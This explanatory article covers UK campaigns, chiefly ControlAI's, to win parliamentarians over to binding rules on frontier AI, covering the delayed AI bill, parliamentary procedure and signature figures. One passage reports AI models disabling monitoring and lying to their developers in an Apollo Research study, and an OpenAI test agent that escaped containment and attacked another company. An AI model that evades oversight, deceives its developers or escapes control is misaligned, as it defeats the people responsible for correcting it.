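# AI safety campaigns to win UK parliamentarians to binding rules on frontier AI

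## The promised AI bill, its delays and what backbench MPs can do

Since late 2024, three organisations have tried to persuade members of the UK Parliament that the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems need binding law. Parliament consists of the House of Commons, whose members (MPs) are elected, and the House of Lords, most of whose members (peers) are appointed. The Labour Party promised such a law before it won the general election of July 2024. It has since governed under prime ministers Keir Starmer and, from July 2026, Andy Burnham, but neither had introduced one by 6 December 2026.

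ControlAI is a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit the development of AI far more capable than people. It asks MPs and peers to publicly put their names to a short statement, and it drafted the bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026 (UnHerd, 2026). PauseAI UK is the British branch of an international volunteer movement that wants companies to stop training more powerful models until someone can show that they are safe. Its supporters protest, write to their MPs and press the companies to keep their safety promises. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is an independent think tank that works on extreme risks, including AI. It works mainly through reports and policy advice, such as its September 2025 study of Britain's readiness for AI-related security incidents, which the lawyer Tom Whittaker summarised in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

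### Frontier AI, superintelligence and the AI Security Institute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one by 2026. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Superintelligence means AI that would far exceed human ability across most tasks. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described it as a hypothetical form of AI that some people believe could slip out of human control. Rules on frontier AI would bind companies whose products people already use, while a ban on superintelligence would apply to work towards something nobody has yet built.

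The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the government. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour renamed it in February 2025. A minister told the Lords that it had tested more than 30 frontier models by November of that year, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), which reproduces the exchange from Hansard, Parliament's official record. In June 2026 a minister said in another answer, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

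All of this access depends on the companies' agreement. In July 2026 a peer pointed out that AISI has no power to make a company deal with it, and the minister who replied did not dispute the point (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A company that breaks a voluntary commitment risks embarrassment and perhaps worse relations with the government. Binding regulation would let a public body enforce a company's legal duties, for example by fining it or ordering it to hand over documents or withdraw a product, depending on what Parliament wrote into the law.

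Data protection, equality and online safety laws already apply to AI developers much as they apply to other firms, and sector regulators enforce them. The gap is in what regulators can do before a model goes on sale. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records a session on 25 February 2026 in which Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, which regulators could block an AI system from deployment if they found significant risks in its design. Narayan gave one example, the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 attaches to automated decisions about people. In most other areas, he said, regulators judge compliance after release. When she put it to him that Britain has no prior approval regime for AI like the one it has for medicines, he answered that AI was more like the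 internet than like a medicine, and that AISI nonetheless assessed models before release and helped developers to reduce the risks it found. The government therefore does assess frontier models before release if the developer agrees, but no official can block a release because of what AISI finds.

### From manifesto promise to postponement, 2024–2025

In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, said that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their testing data, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The party's manifesto for the July election, quoted by Computer Weekly, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", along with a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The regulation would cover only a few developers,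 whereas the European Union's AI Act covers a far wider range of firms and uses. The day after the election, the newsletter Transformer reported that Kyle had earlier said Labour would give AISI a basis in statute and legally require frontier companies to release their safety data. It expected the result to look like a formal version of promises the companies had already made.

The first official text was the King's Speech of 17 July 2024. The government writes this speech, which the King reads out at the opening of each parliamentary session, to list the laws it intends to pass during the session, usually about a year. The 2024 speech said that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and that the purpose was "to place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Ministers had not yet said what the law would contain.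 The Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) gives a title in square brackets for most of the planned laws, including the Employment Rights Bill in the sentence just before the one on AI, but it gives no title for an AI bill. The law firm Taylor Wessing pointed out in *UK AI, data and cybersecurity legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024) that the list of bills in the speech's background notes did not include AI legislation either.

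Kyle, by then technology secretary, promised that a consultation would follow "shortly", but it did not. More than a year later, a parliamentarian complained in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill* that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had produced neither the consultation nor the bill.

The Guardian reported the first postponement in February 2025. Labour sources told the paper that ministers had meant to publish a short bill before the previous Christmas but had delayed it until the summer at the earliest, to keep in step with Donald Trump's new administration. The bill would have required companies to hand over large models for AISI to test. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), a law firm's note from early March, discussed the delay alongside two other events that winter: Vice President JD Vance's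 attack on "excessive" regulation at the AI summit in Paris, and Britain's decision not to sign the summit's declaration, which other countries endorsed. The American explanation is plausible, but it came from unnamed party sources. Ministers were vaguer on the record. Asked on 29 April 2025 whether the government planned AI legislation that year, the science minister Lord Vallance said that it remained committed to legislating and was "continuing to refine our proposals", according to the Hansard text on Parallel Parliament (2025).

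The government postponed the bill again in June 2025, this time because of its contents. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* cited another Guardian report, which quoted Kyle as saying the government would replace the short bill with a broader one that also covered copyright, and would introduce it in the next session. The Guardian's sources thought the next King's Speech might come in May 2026, so the wait would be at least a year.

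Widening the bill to include copyright was a setback for anyone who cared mainly about frontier models, because the safety testing duties then also had to wait for the copyright dispute. Artists, publishers and AI companies were fighting over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work without permission, which had little to do with safety testing. In the Lords on 17 November 2025, the minister said she could not "confirm the timing of any such Bill". When a peer pressed her on copyright, she said it would be premature to settle the nature or timing of legislation before talks with the creative industries had finished. By July 2026, ministers were conceding that their earlier copyright proposals had won over neither the creative industries nor the technology companies, and that work on a replacement would continue through the summer and beyond.

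### The 2026 King's Speech and the change of prime minister

Compulsory testing was still part of official thinking in the spring of 2026. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly listed frontier AI among the subjects on which the government had indicated a need for primary legislation (an Act of Parliament). Yet the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which opened the 2026–27 session, did not mention AI. Jones (2026) pointed out the omission at once in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*.

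The notes that accompany the speech, in the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), do mention AI, under the Regulating for Growth Bill. The bill would let ministers create "sandboxes", trials in which they could relax or suspend existing rules for a time, under strict controls, so that companies could test new products in real conditions. The notes list AI among the relevant technologies and cite a figure that nearly a third of the leaders of British AI start-ups were thinking of moving abroad, partly because of regulatory complexity. They also state that the bill does not amount to deregulation and list safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights. Even so, the AI measure ministers chose for the session would lift legal requirements from companies during trials, whereas the 2024 promise had been to add some. The same programme included the Cyber Security and Resilience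 Bill, to which parliamentarians proposed adding AI powers later in the year.

Starmer's government had little time left to reconsider. After Labour did badly in the May local elections, Starmer announced on 22 June that he would resign once the party had chosen a successor. On 16 July, four days before the handover, a minister in the Lords summed up the position on AI as "we will legislate where we need to" and said the best method was regulation fitted to each sector. So the short bill that would have made testing by AISI compulsory never reached Parliament under Starmer. Burnham became prime minister on 20 July, as Xinhua's *Andy Burnham officially becomes British prime minister* (2026) reported.

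Within two days Burnham had broken up the department responsible for the bill. techUK, a trade body, had published an open letter against the plan before he took office, according to The Stack's *UK tech industry pleads don't do it to rumours of DSIT's demise* (2026). The government said in its *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026), dated 22 July, that technology and innovation were not separate sectors of the economy and so belonged in the departments where they would have the most direct effect. Responsibility for AI went to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank that thought the old department "made sense".

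The reorganisation had mixed effects for campaigners. It displaced the team that had spent two years on the bill, but it also moved AI policy into the prime minister's office and gave the AI minister, still Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. His new rank did not bring a bill any closer. At the Labour conference that autumn he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", while Burnham spoke of using Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to put AI "centre stage" and then develop a global code.

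### What a backbencher can and cannot force

The campaigns direct most of their effort at backbenchers, the MPs and peers who are neither ministers nor opposition spokespeople. The rules of the Commons give backbench MPs little control over its time. Government business comes first at every sitting except, in an ordinary session, on 20 days for the opposition parties, 35 days for subjects that backbenchers choose and 13 Fridays for backbenchers' own bills. Ministers can introduce a bill whenever they like and find the time to pass it. An MP who wants a law that ministers do not want has to use one of these exceptions.

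Written questions are the easiest tool to use. An MP or peer can ask a minister about almost anything within that minister's responsibilities, and by convention the answer is published within a week or two. Ministers have to reply, but they need not give much detail. The writer in PoliticsHome had asked the technology secretary when he planned to publish a consultation on regulating frontier AI, and cited the response as one of several that contained nothing concrete. Oral questions are harder to deflect, because other members can follow up immediately. The ministerial answers of April 2025, November 2025 and July 2026 all came from short question sessions in the Lords. Without those questions there would be much less evidence of how the government's position shifted, though neither written nor oral questions can oblige a minister to change policy.

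A debate takes up more of a minister's time, because a minister has to attend and reply. Backbenchers can bid for one in the Commons chamber or in Westminster Hall, a second debating room, and a public petition with 100,000 signatures usually leads to one too. Westminster Hall debates normally end without a decision. In the chamber, MPs can sometimes vote on a backbench motion, but these motions aren't legally binding, and governments have often ignored those that pass.

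Only two of the tools can produce law. The first is the new clause, an amendment that would add a section to a bill already going through Parliament. Any MP can propose one, but it must fall within the bill's scope, so a clause on frontier models needs a bill on a closely related subject, such as cyber security. In the Commons, the chair or the Speaker also chooses which amendments members will debate and vote on. If both Houses agree to a clause, it becomes law with the rest of the bill, whether or not ministers wanted it. In practice, a government with a large majority can defeat any clause it dislikes if its MPs stay united, and sponsors often withdraw theirs in return for a ministerial assurance. A clause has a better chance in the Lords, where no party has a majority and peers can debate every amendment tabled. But the Commons can remove what the Lords has added, and after a few exchanges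 the Lords normally gives way. Even a clause that fails can make ministers argue in detail against a safety measure and whip their own MPs to oppose it, which is uncomfortable for them.

The second route is for a backbencher to introduce a bill, most quickly under the Ten Minute Rule. On most Tuesdays and Wednesdays, one backbencher may speak for up to ten minutes in favour of a proposed bill, at a time when the chamber is often well attended. One opponent may reply for the same length of time. If the House agrees, the bill receives its first reading, a formality, and joins the queue for a second reading, the first debate on its principles. It usually gets no further, because bills whose sponsors won places in an annual ballot go ahead of it on the 13 Fridays set aside for backbench bills. When time runs out at half past two, a single MP can block any bill still waiting by calling "object".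 A bill that has not passed by the end of the session lapses, unless the government decides to give it time. Most sponsors know this, so they use the slot for publicity or to present ministers with a worked-out text.

Backbench bills in the Lords face similar obstacles. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, proposed an "AI Authority" to oversee how regulators deal with the technology. The page for UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists a first reading on 4 March 2025 and no later stage in a session that ran into 2026. *The future of UK AI regulation*, by the law firm Kennedys, discussed an earlier version and noted that such bills seldom succeed but start debates and test parliamentary support for an idea.

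Select committees, finally, are cross-party groups that choose their own subjects, question witnesses and publish recommendations. They can summon private individuals and company executives, but have little power to punish a refusal. They cannot summon MPs or peers, so ministers attend by convention. The government is expected to reply to each report within about two months and can reject every recommendation in it. Persistence does not guarantee a result either. At Narayan's hearing, the Labour MP Dame Chi Onwurah reminded him that a Commons committee had asked for an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation in 2023. Committees are good at getting a minister to explain a policy at length, under questions from people who have read the evidence. They can also press ministers for answers after a decision. Two weeks after Burnham announced the end of the science department, the Commons committee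 that had monitored it wrote to three secretaries of state to ask where its teams and duties would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

Even the prime minister faces this kind of questioning. On 30 November 2026, days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in which he said there was evidence of AI assistance, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than human control of it. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he wanted a G20 agreement in 2027. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026), published the next day, listed the four principles Burnham had set out by then: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and maximising benefits while reducing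 risks. The government had still not committed to a new law.

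## ControlAI: the case against superintelligence and the drive for signatures

ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, which would go much further than the testing duties in Labour's promised bill. But it recruited its supporters in Parliament by asking them to sign a statement that goes no further than the regulation Labour had already promised, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many politicians want a ban.

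### The argument for a ban

*The Direct Institutional Plan*, a strategy ControlAI published early in the campaign, describes superintelligence as systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined". AI companies are racing to build them. The group's homepage, *Superintelligent AI*, warns that such systems could exist before 2030 and that nobody knows how to contain or control them. ControlAI argues that people would then lose the power to decide their own future, and might die out, whichever company or country had built the system. It therefore wants a prohibition that covers everyone.

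The claim about control surprised many of the politicians ControlAI met, who had apparently assumed that engineers decide what their software does. Leticia García Martínez, who leads the group's work with British parliamentarians, explains the claim with the line "AI is grown, not built" in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). Engineers write the procedure that trains a model on large amounts of data, but nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, and inspecting the finished network reveals little about why it acts as it does. She quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessing that researchers understood perhaps 3% of how these systems work. A system can deceive people without being conscious or evil if it works out that its developer's plan does not serve its own goals.

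Experimental support comes from studies such as one that Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, published in December 2024. The researchers gave several leading models a goal and let them discover that their developers had other aims or meant to replace them. Some models tried to disable the monitoring or lied about what they had done. Because the situations were artificial, the study showed that models could behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use. The campaign gained a real case in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). The agent was reportedly loose for a week before OpenAI realised. Neither the study nor the incident comes close to proving that superintelligence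 would kill everyone, but both support the narrower claim that developers cannot yet guarantee what their systems will do.

From there ControlAI compares AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge will bear several times its expected load, and drug companies have to complete trials before they sell a medicine. García Martínez argues that since high-risk industries face strict safety standards and AI is comparable to them, AI should face strict standards too. Anyone who disagrees must argue either that the existing standards are excessive or that AI is different from those industries. Narayan made the second argument when he likened AI to the internet.

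Even if the comparison holds, it supports licensing more directly than a ban, since medicines regulators do not forbid drug research. To justify a ban, ControlAI must also argue that no company could show a superintelligent system to be safe in the foreseeable future. AI researchers disagree about that. The group's programme includes both a ban and licensing. It would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and prohibit capabilities that might lead to it, such as hacking and automated AI research. It would also require companies to get a licence for advanced development and to show, before they run a system, that it will not use the forbidden capabilities.

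ControlAI does not object to specialised AI that helps scientists and doctors, so it can answer the charge that it opposes technology in general. But the models behind products like ChatGPT are neither specialised nor superintelligent, and most of the frontier companies' work goes into them. The point at which a ban would begin to affect those models depends on how superintelligence is defined. The homepage defines it as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", which differs from the definition in the strategy document. Power and intelligence are not the same, and neither definition gives a regulator anything to measure. The list of forbidden capabilities is more practical because a tester can check, for example, whether a model can hack into a computer.

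### Why ControlAI briefs politicians one by one

ControlAI calls its method the Direct Institutional Plan. The first step is to write policies that would prevent superintelligence. The second is to "inform every relevant person in the democratic process", including legislators, officials, journalists and civil society groups, and persuade each of them to take a position on those policies. In an essay on the plan's design, archived by Longterm Wiki, ControlAI complained that other plans dealt with only parts of the problem and did so "secretively, slowly, and undemocratically". ControlAI deliberately keeps its own approach simple. It tells every politician openly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, then asks for a public commitment.

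ControlAI had practical reasons to begin with legislators. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituency work, and some peers have none. García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the politicians in the first round of meetings were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for basic tasks. One staffer thought ChatGPT was useful only for writing mediocre chicken recipes. Few people in these offices have time to read research on AI risk, but several told ControlAI that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits.

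ControlAI also wants the signatures to be public because it hopes to create what it calls common knowledge, where politicians know about the risk and know that their colleagues know too. An MP who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking eccentric. Once dozens of colleagues have signed, speaking up is easier. García Martínez says in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, which covers the period up to February 2026, that the first few signatures were the hardest to get for this reason.

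ControlAI sees Britain as a starting point. Andrea Miotti (2026), its founder and chief executive, called it the group's "proof of concept" in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*. He wants a critical mass of countries to take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war. They would pass national bans and then agree an international one modelled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties, with inspections and possibly sanctions. The plan depends on other countries because most frontier companies are American or Chinese, and a British ban would not stop them at home.

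The plan covers ministers too, but ControlAI has had far less access to them than to backbenchers. lgonza and a co-author, both members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, published an assessment of the campaign in 2026 and acknowledged the conflict of interest. From official disclosures, they counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and late 2025, against about one with ControlAI. The count leaves out private contacts, and ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies. Still, the companies were talking mostly to the ministers who decide whether to introduce a bill, whereas backbenchers can only ask for one.

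### What a signatory agrees to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is four sentences long, and each commits the signatory to something different.

In the first sentence, the signatory notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They did say this, in a 2023 open statement whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Most politicians who sign probably take the warning seriously, but they can agree that it was made without having a view on whether it was right.

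In the second sentence, the signatory agrees that specialised AI can boost growth, innovation and public services, a claim almost any politician could accept.

The third contains the boldest claim in the statement: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." A more cautious drafter might have written "could" instead of "would". Signatories make this claim in their own name rather than attributing it to experts. But the statement does not define superintelligence or estimate when it might arrive, so people with quite different ideas of the danger can sign it, including those who fear that a hostile state will build superintelligence first and those who fear the machine itself.

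The demand comes in the fourth sentence, where signatories say Britain can have AI's benefits and reduce its risks by keeping its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The wording closely follows Labour's manifesto, so signing is a low-risk form of public dissent for a Labour MP, who is asking the government to do what the party told voters it would do. An opposition politician can sign to point out a broken promise. The statement does not mention a ban, a pause in development or a treaty, and a law that only required companies to submit their models to AISI for testing would satisfy it.

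Descriptions of the campaign often go further than this. ControlAI's homepage calls it a campaign "on preventing extinction risk from AI", and García Martínez wrote that the signatories had acknowledged the concern that AI poses such a risk. Both descriptions are defensible, but readers could easily conclude from them that more than a hundred politicians expect AI to threaten human survival. Ahmed came closer to the text by describing it as a campaign to have the government recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, but left out the regulation.

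ControlAI's statement for British parliamentarians is milder than two of its other statements. Its *Campaign Statement* for German politicians calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI seems to have adapted that text from a Canadian one, because it still has Canada negotiating the regime. *Sign our open statement*, the version for the general public, demands binding rules "to prevent the development of dangerous AI models" and had more than 200,000 signatures by ControlAI's count.

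García Martínez says openly that the British statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition, and that ControlAI moved on to "the case for a prohibition in the foreseeable future" as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. Asking for a small commitment before a larger one is not improper, and a politician can refuse the second request. But only the responses to that second request can show which politicians support a ban.

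### The draft bill for No 10

ControlAI has also drafted a full bill of its own. On its campaign page, it tells MPs and peers that parliamentary lawyers helped with the drafting, that it has presented the draft to the prime minister's office, and that it would be honoured if one of them introduced the bill. It calls the bill "surgical" and says it would regulate frontier AI systems, which suggests a few narrow duties for a few developers.

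In its strategy document, however, ControlAI presents the draft bill as a way "to pass our policies into law", and those policies start with a ban on superintelligence. The two accounts are consistent if the bill both regulated frontier developers and banned superintelligence, but an MP who answered the appeal for a champion might have expected a more modest bill.

Starmer's government never introduced the draft, so ControlAI needed a backbencher to introduce it. On ControlAI's page about its British work, the actor and writer Stephen Fry urged MPs to bring in "ControlAI's Bill" as a private member's bill, the kind a backbencher can introduce. Fry compared the threat from superintelligence to that from nuclear power. The bill Sobel eventually introduced for ControlAI was an outright prohibition.

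### From a cold email to action in Parliament

ControlAI began with no contacts at Westminster. García Martínez first looked for politicians with a known interest in AI, which was slow, and then started writing to people who had shown none. More of them replied than expected. The main lesson was to keep following up, because an overloaded office tends to answer whatever is at the top of the inbox. García Martínez said nobody was angry about the reminders and some were grateful. At the end of each meeting, ControlAI asked which colleagues might be interested, so later approaches could start from an introduction.

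A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two members of ControlAI's staff usually attend. They start by handing over the 2023 statement with its list of signatories. They have learned not to open by saying that AI could cause human extinction, because the politician then asks a campaigner with no scientific authority to prove it. García Martínez describes politicians scanning the page and stopping at names they recognise, such as Bill Gates. The briefer then explains why the signatories are worried, starting with how developers train AI systems and avoiding technical terms.

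The briefers bring newspaper articles, which politicians often ask to keep, and polling that ControlAI carried out with YouGov. In that poll, 79% of the British public supported creating an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. But it is easy to agree that products should be safe, and the answers give little indication of how many people would change their vote over the issue.

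Some objections come up repeatedly. One politician said that if a company was building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it, and the briefers asked whether boards always prevented harm. Others were defeatist, asking how governments could manage something this powerful if they could not keep videos of suicides off the internet. García Martínez replies that this is a reason to act before the technology exists. The briefers give every party the same account. García Martínez had expected meetings with Labour and Conservative politicians to feel different, but found that party mattered less than whether a politician had a background in computing or a child who worked in technology.

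ControlAI then asks parliamentarians to sign its statement. When it first showed the draft to MPs and staffers, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits to having sometimes believed them. ControlAI kept the word because it regarded the warning as the whole point and thought a handful of opinions too small a sample to justify dropping it. Parliamentarians did sign. The statement attributes the warning to Nobel Prize winners and company heads, which may have helped, since politicians can sign without making the prediction themselves.

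A signature puts the politician's name, and often a photograph, on ControlAI's website. ControlAI then tries to get the politician to speak publicly in their own words and, after that, to act in Parliament. lgonza's assessment credits the briefings with 20 public statements on extinction risk from superintelligence. One politician interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" and García Martínez has since tried to mention practical steps earlier. Supporters raised superintelligence in two Lords debates in January 2026 and, with advice from ControlAI on the text, proposed emergency powers over AI that March.

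ControlAI also reaches MPs through their constituents, using a website tool that helps people write to their MP. Miotti reports more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers, from over 30,000 people. The British share looks modest. About a quarter of the roughly 200,000 people on ControlAI's mailing list live in Britain. lgonza estimates that they have sent over 10,000 emails, which led directly to between five and ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The emails may also have made MPs more willing to accept a meeting. Through the tool, ControlAI invites constituents to call for legislation prohibiting superintelligence, which goes further than the statement.

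### 125 signatures, counted against seats and staff

By 5 May 2026, according to lgonza's assessment, 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 belonged to the devolved legislatures: the Scottish Parliament, the Senedd in Wales and the Northern Ireland Assembly, which have no vote on a Westminster bill. The figures come largely from ControlAI, but anyone can check the names. The public list that month had 120 different ones, all five of the missing signatories being from Westminster. (It also listed one MP twice.)

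| Legislature | Names on the public list | Seats | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 44 | 650 | 6.8% |
| House of Lords | 44 | about 800 | about 5.5% |
| Scottish Parliament | 16 | 129 | 12.4% |
| Senedd | 9 | 60 | 15.0% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 7 | 90 | 7.8% |

ControlAI therefore did best in the chambers with the least power over the promised bill. The assessment puts the share of all parliamentarians who signed at about 8.9%, which is too high, apparently because it divides all 125 signatories by the number of seats at Westminster alone. Dividing by the seats in all five chambers gives about 7%. The 93 Westminster signatories make up between 6% and 7% of the two Houses.

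The devolved total also soon went out of date. Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May, two days after the count, and 25 of the 32 devolved signatories sat in those two parliaments. Any who retired or lost their seats were no longer legislators by the end of that week.

About three of ControlAI's staff worked on the British Parliament, which comes to four staff-years over the 16 months that the assessment uses. That gives 31 signatures per staff-year, or 23 if only Westminster counts. The assessment begins in December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September and the systematic ones to November. Counting from September, with the same staffing, gives 25 signatures per staff-year, 19 of them at Westminster. These figures exclude the colleagues who ran the website, mailing list and press work, in a team that grew from 9 to 15 people and also campaigned abroad. Even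 the lowest figure is good for a group that started without contacts.

ControlAI held over 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians it briefed who did not already support the campaign went on to sign. This rate leaves out anyone who signed without a meeting, as well as the large majority of parliamentarians who ignored ControlAI's emails or declined to meet. People who spend 45 minutes hearing about AI risk are likely to be more open to the argument than their colleagues. The rate shows that the briefing works on them, but not that half of Parliament would sign if briefed.

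The 48.5% rate also cannot account for all of the signatures. Even if all 160 meetings had been first briefings, it would have produced about 78 supporters, leaving 47 who signed in some other way. The real gap is probably wider, because some of the meetings were follow-ups. No more than ten signed because of emails from constituents. Most of the others presumably signed because a colleague had, or had made up their minds before the meeting started. This fits García Martínez's account of how the campaign grew. The first ten supporters were hard to win, and the next 30 or 40 came steadily through briefings. After that, existing supporters began to make introductions and each new signature took less effort.

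The rate was only about one in three in May 2025. For the average to reach nearly one in two a year later, ControlAI must have persuaded around 60% of the people it briefed in between, if it calculated both figures the same way. Practice would explain some of the improvement, and so would a list of signatories that a hesitant MP could check for friends.

### 100 supporters in December 2025, and the count since

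The campaign first drew wide attention in December 2025. *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025) reported ControlAI's announcement on 11 December that it had passed 100 supporters that week. ControlAI called them "the world's first such coalition to recognize the threat posed by AI". The Guardian had covered the campaign three days earlier. According to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*, the Guardian article was about politicians who feared that industry lobbying and American pressure were making ministers too cautious.

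The total of 100 included devolved politicians, although some coverage implied that it counted only Westminster members. Five months later, the campaign still had only 93 supporters at Westminster. The claim to be first is plausible. lgonza and the co-author looked for earlier coalitions in the American, European, British and Canadian legislatures and found none, but they acknowledge that their search was not exhaustive.

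Soon afterwards García Martínez wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster", which was a fair description of 2025. ControlAI had roughly 25 supporters in mid-May, if one in three of the 70 or so people it had briefed had signed, and 100 in early December, a gain of about 11 a month. Over the next five months it added 25, or five a month. Ahmed put the total at more than 125 in late July 2026, and ControlAI's homepage still listed "over 125" in August, the latest published total as of 6 December 2026. Growth may have slowed simply because ControlAI had already signed up the politicians who were easiest to persuade. It had also begun to put its effort into the ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers endorsed the ban in a letter to Burnham in September.

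### Who signed, and why

The supporters come from nearly every part of Parliament. The Conservatives include Viscount Camrose, who was minister for AI in Sunak's government, and Sir John Whittingdale, a former culture secretary. The Labour supporters include Anneliese Dodds, a former minister, John McDonnell, from the left of the party, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary. Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online, and Lord Butler of Brockwell, a former head of the civil service, are supporters who sit in the Lords without a party. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who has worked on AI policy for years, and two bishops have also signed.

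Support in the Commons is less even than that list suggests. Of the 44 MPs named in May 2026, 25 had won their seats for Labour, which had 411 MPs after the 2024 election. Three were Conservatives and one was a Liberal Democrat, from a party with 72 seats. All four Greens elected in 2024 had signed, as had all four Plaid Cymru MPs and five of the nine Scottish National Party MPs. No Reform UK MP had signed. The campaign is cross-party, but it is strongest in small parties that will not form a government. Even if all 25 Labour signatories had voted against the whip, they would not have come close to defeating it.

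Their reasons vary. Lord Browne argues from a defence perspective. In an endorsement on ControlAI's homepage, he said that every breakthrough technology changes the balance of power and that losing control of superintelligence could be catastrophic or even existential: "Control must come first". His argument is close to ControlAI's own.

Baroness Berger, a Labour peer and former MP who has become one of the campaign's main advocates, combines the case against superintelligence with a worry about national independence. Berger told Ahmed that Britain is "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models", while the leading companies race towards something they admit could threaten humanity. Berger said success would mean serious investment in Britain's own AI and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place". ControlAI can accommodate this as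 long as the investment goes into specialised systems. If Britain tried to build rivals to the leading American models, Berger's two aims would start to conflict.

ControlAI does not attribute its support in Parliament to its briefings alone. García Martínez mentions two outside influences: sexualised deepfakes, which led some parliamentarians to doubt that existing law was adequate, and the speed at which AI was becoming part of everyday life. Politicians who became interested in AI because of deepfakes might be content with a law that did not address extinction.

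### Donors, Jaan Tallinn and the charge of hype

In its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, filed from a Washington address, ControlAI lists gifts and donations as its main source of income for 2025. ControlAI says it is a non-profit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) organisation in the United States. The 501(c)(4) form allows a group to lobby without the limits that apply to American charities. Neither Britain nor the United States requires such organisations to publish their donors' names, so outsiders depend on what ControlAI and its donors choose to disclose.

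The best-known backer is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and whom The Guardian named in its December 2025 article. He has supported work on the dangers of AI for well over a decade and is one of the donors behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, which pay for much of it. He is also an investor in Anthropic and led its first large funding round in 2021, so he stands to make money if one of the frontier companies the campaign warns politicians about succeeds.

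Tallinn's stake in Anthropic raises the suspicion that the campaign serves the company, perhaps by burdening its competitors with rules that it could easily meet. The campaign statement alone does little to dispel this, since established companies can often cope with regulation better than newcomers can. ControlAI's full programme makes the suspicion less plausible. Anthropic uses its frontier models to speed up its own research, and ControlAI would require it to apply for a licence to build such models and forbid it to automate that research. An investor looking for a return would be unlikely to fund that. Politicians should still know about Tallinn's stake before signing, and it would matter more if ControlAI ever softened its position on automated research.

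The briefers also hear a related criticism from politicians, that company heads talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful and attract investment. García Martínez calls this "a fair concern". The reply is that people with nothing to sell have given the same warning. Hinton left Google to speak freely, and some employees of AI companies were prepared to give up millions of dollars in shares to do so. This is a good answer to the charge that the warnings are only marketing, but it does not show that they are correct. ControlAI also relies on the same company heads in the first sentence of its statement.

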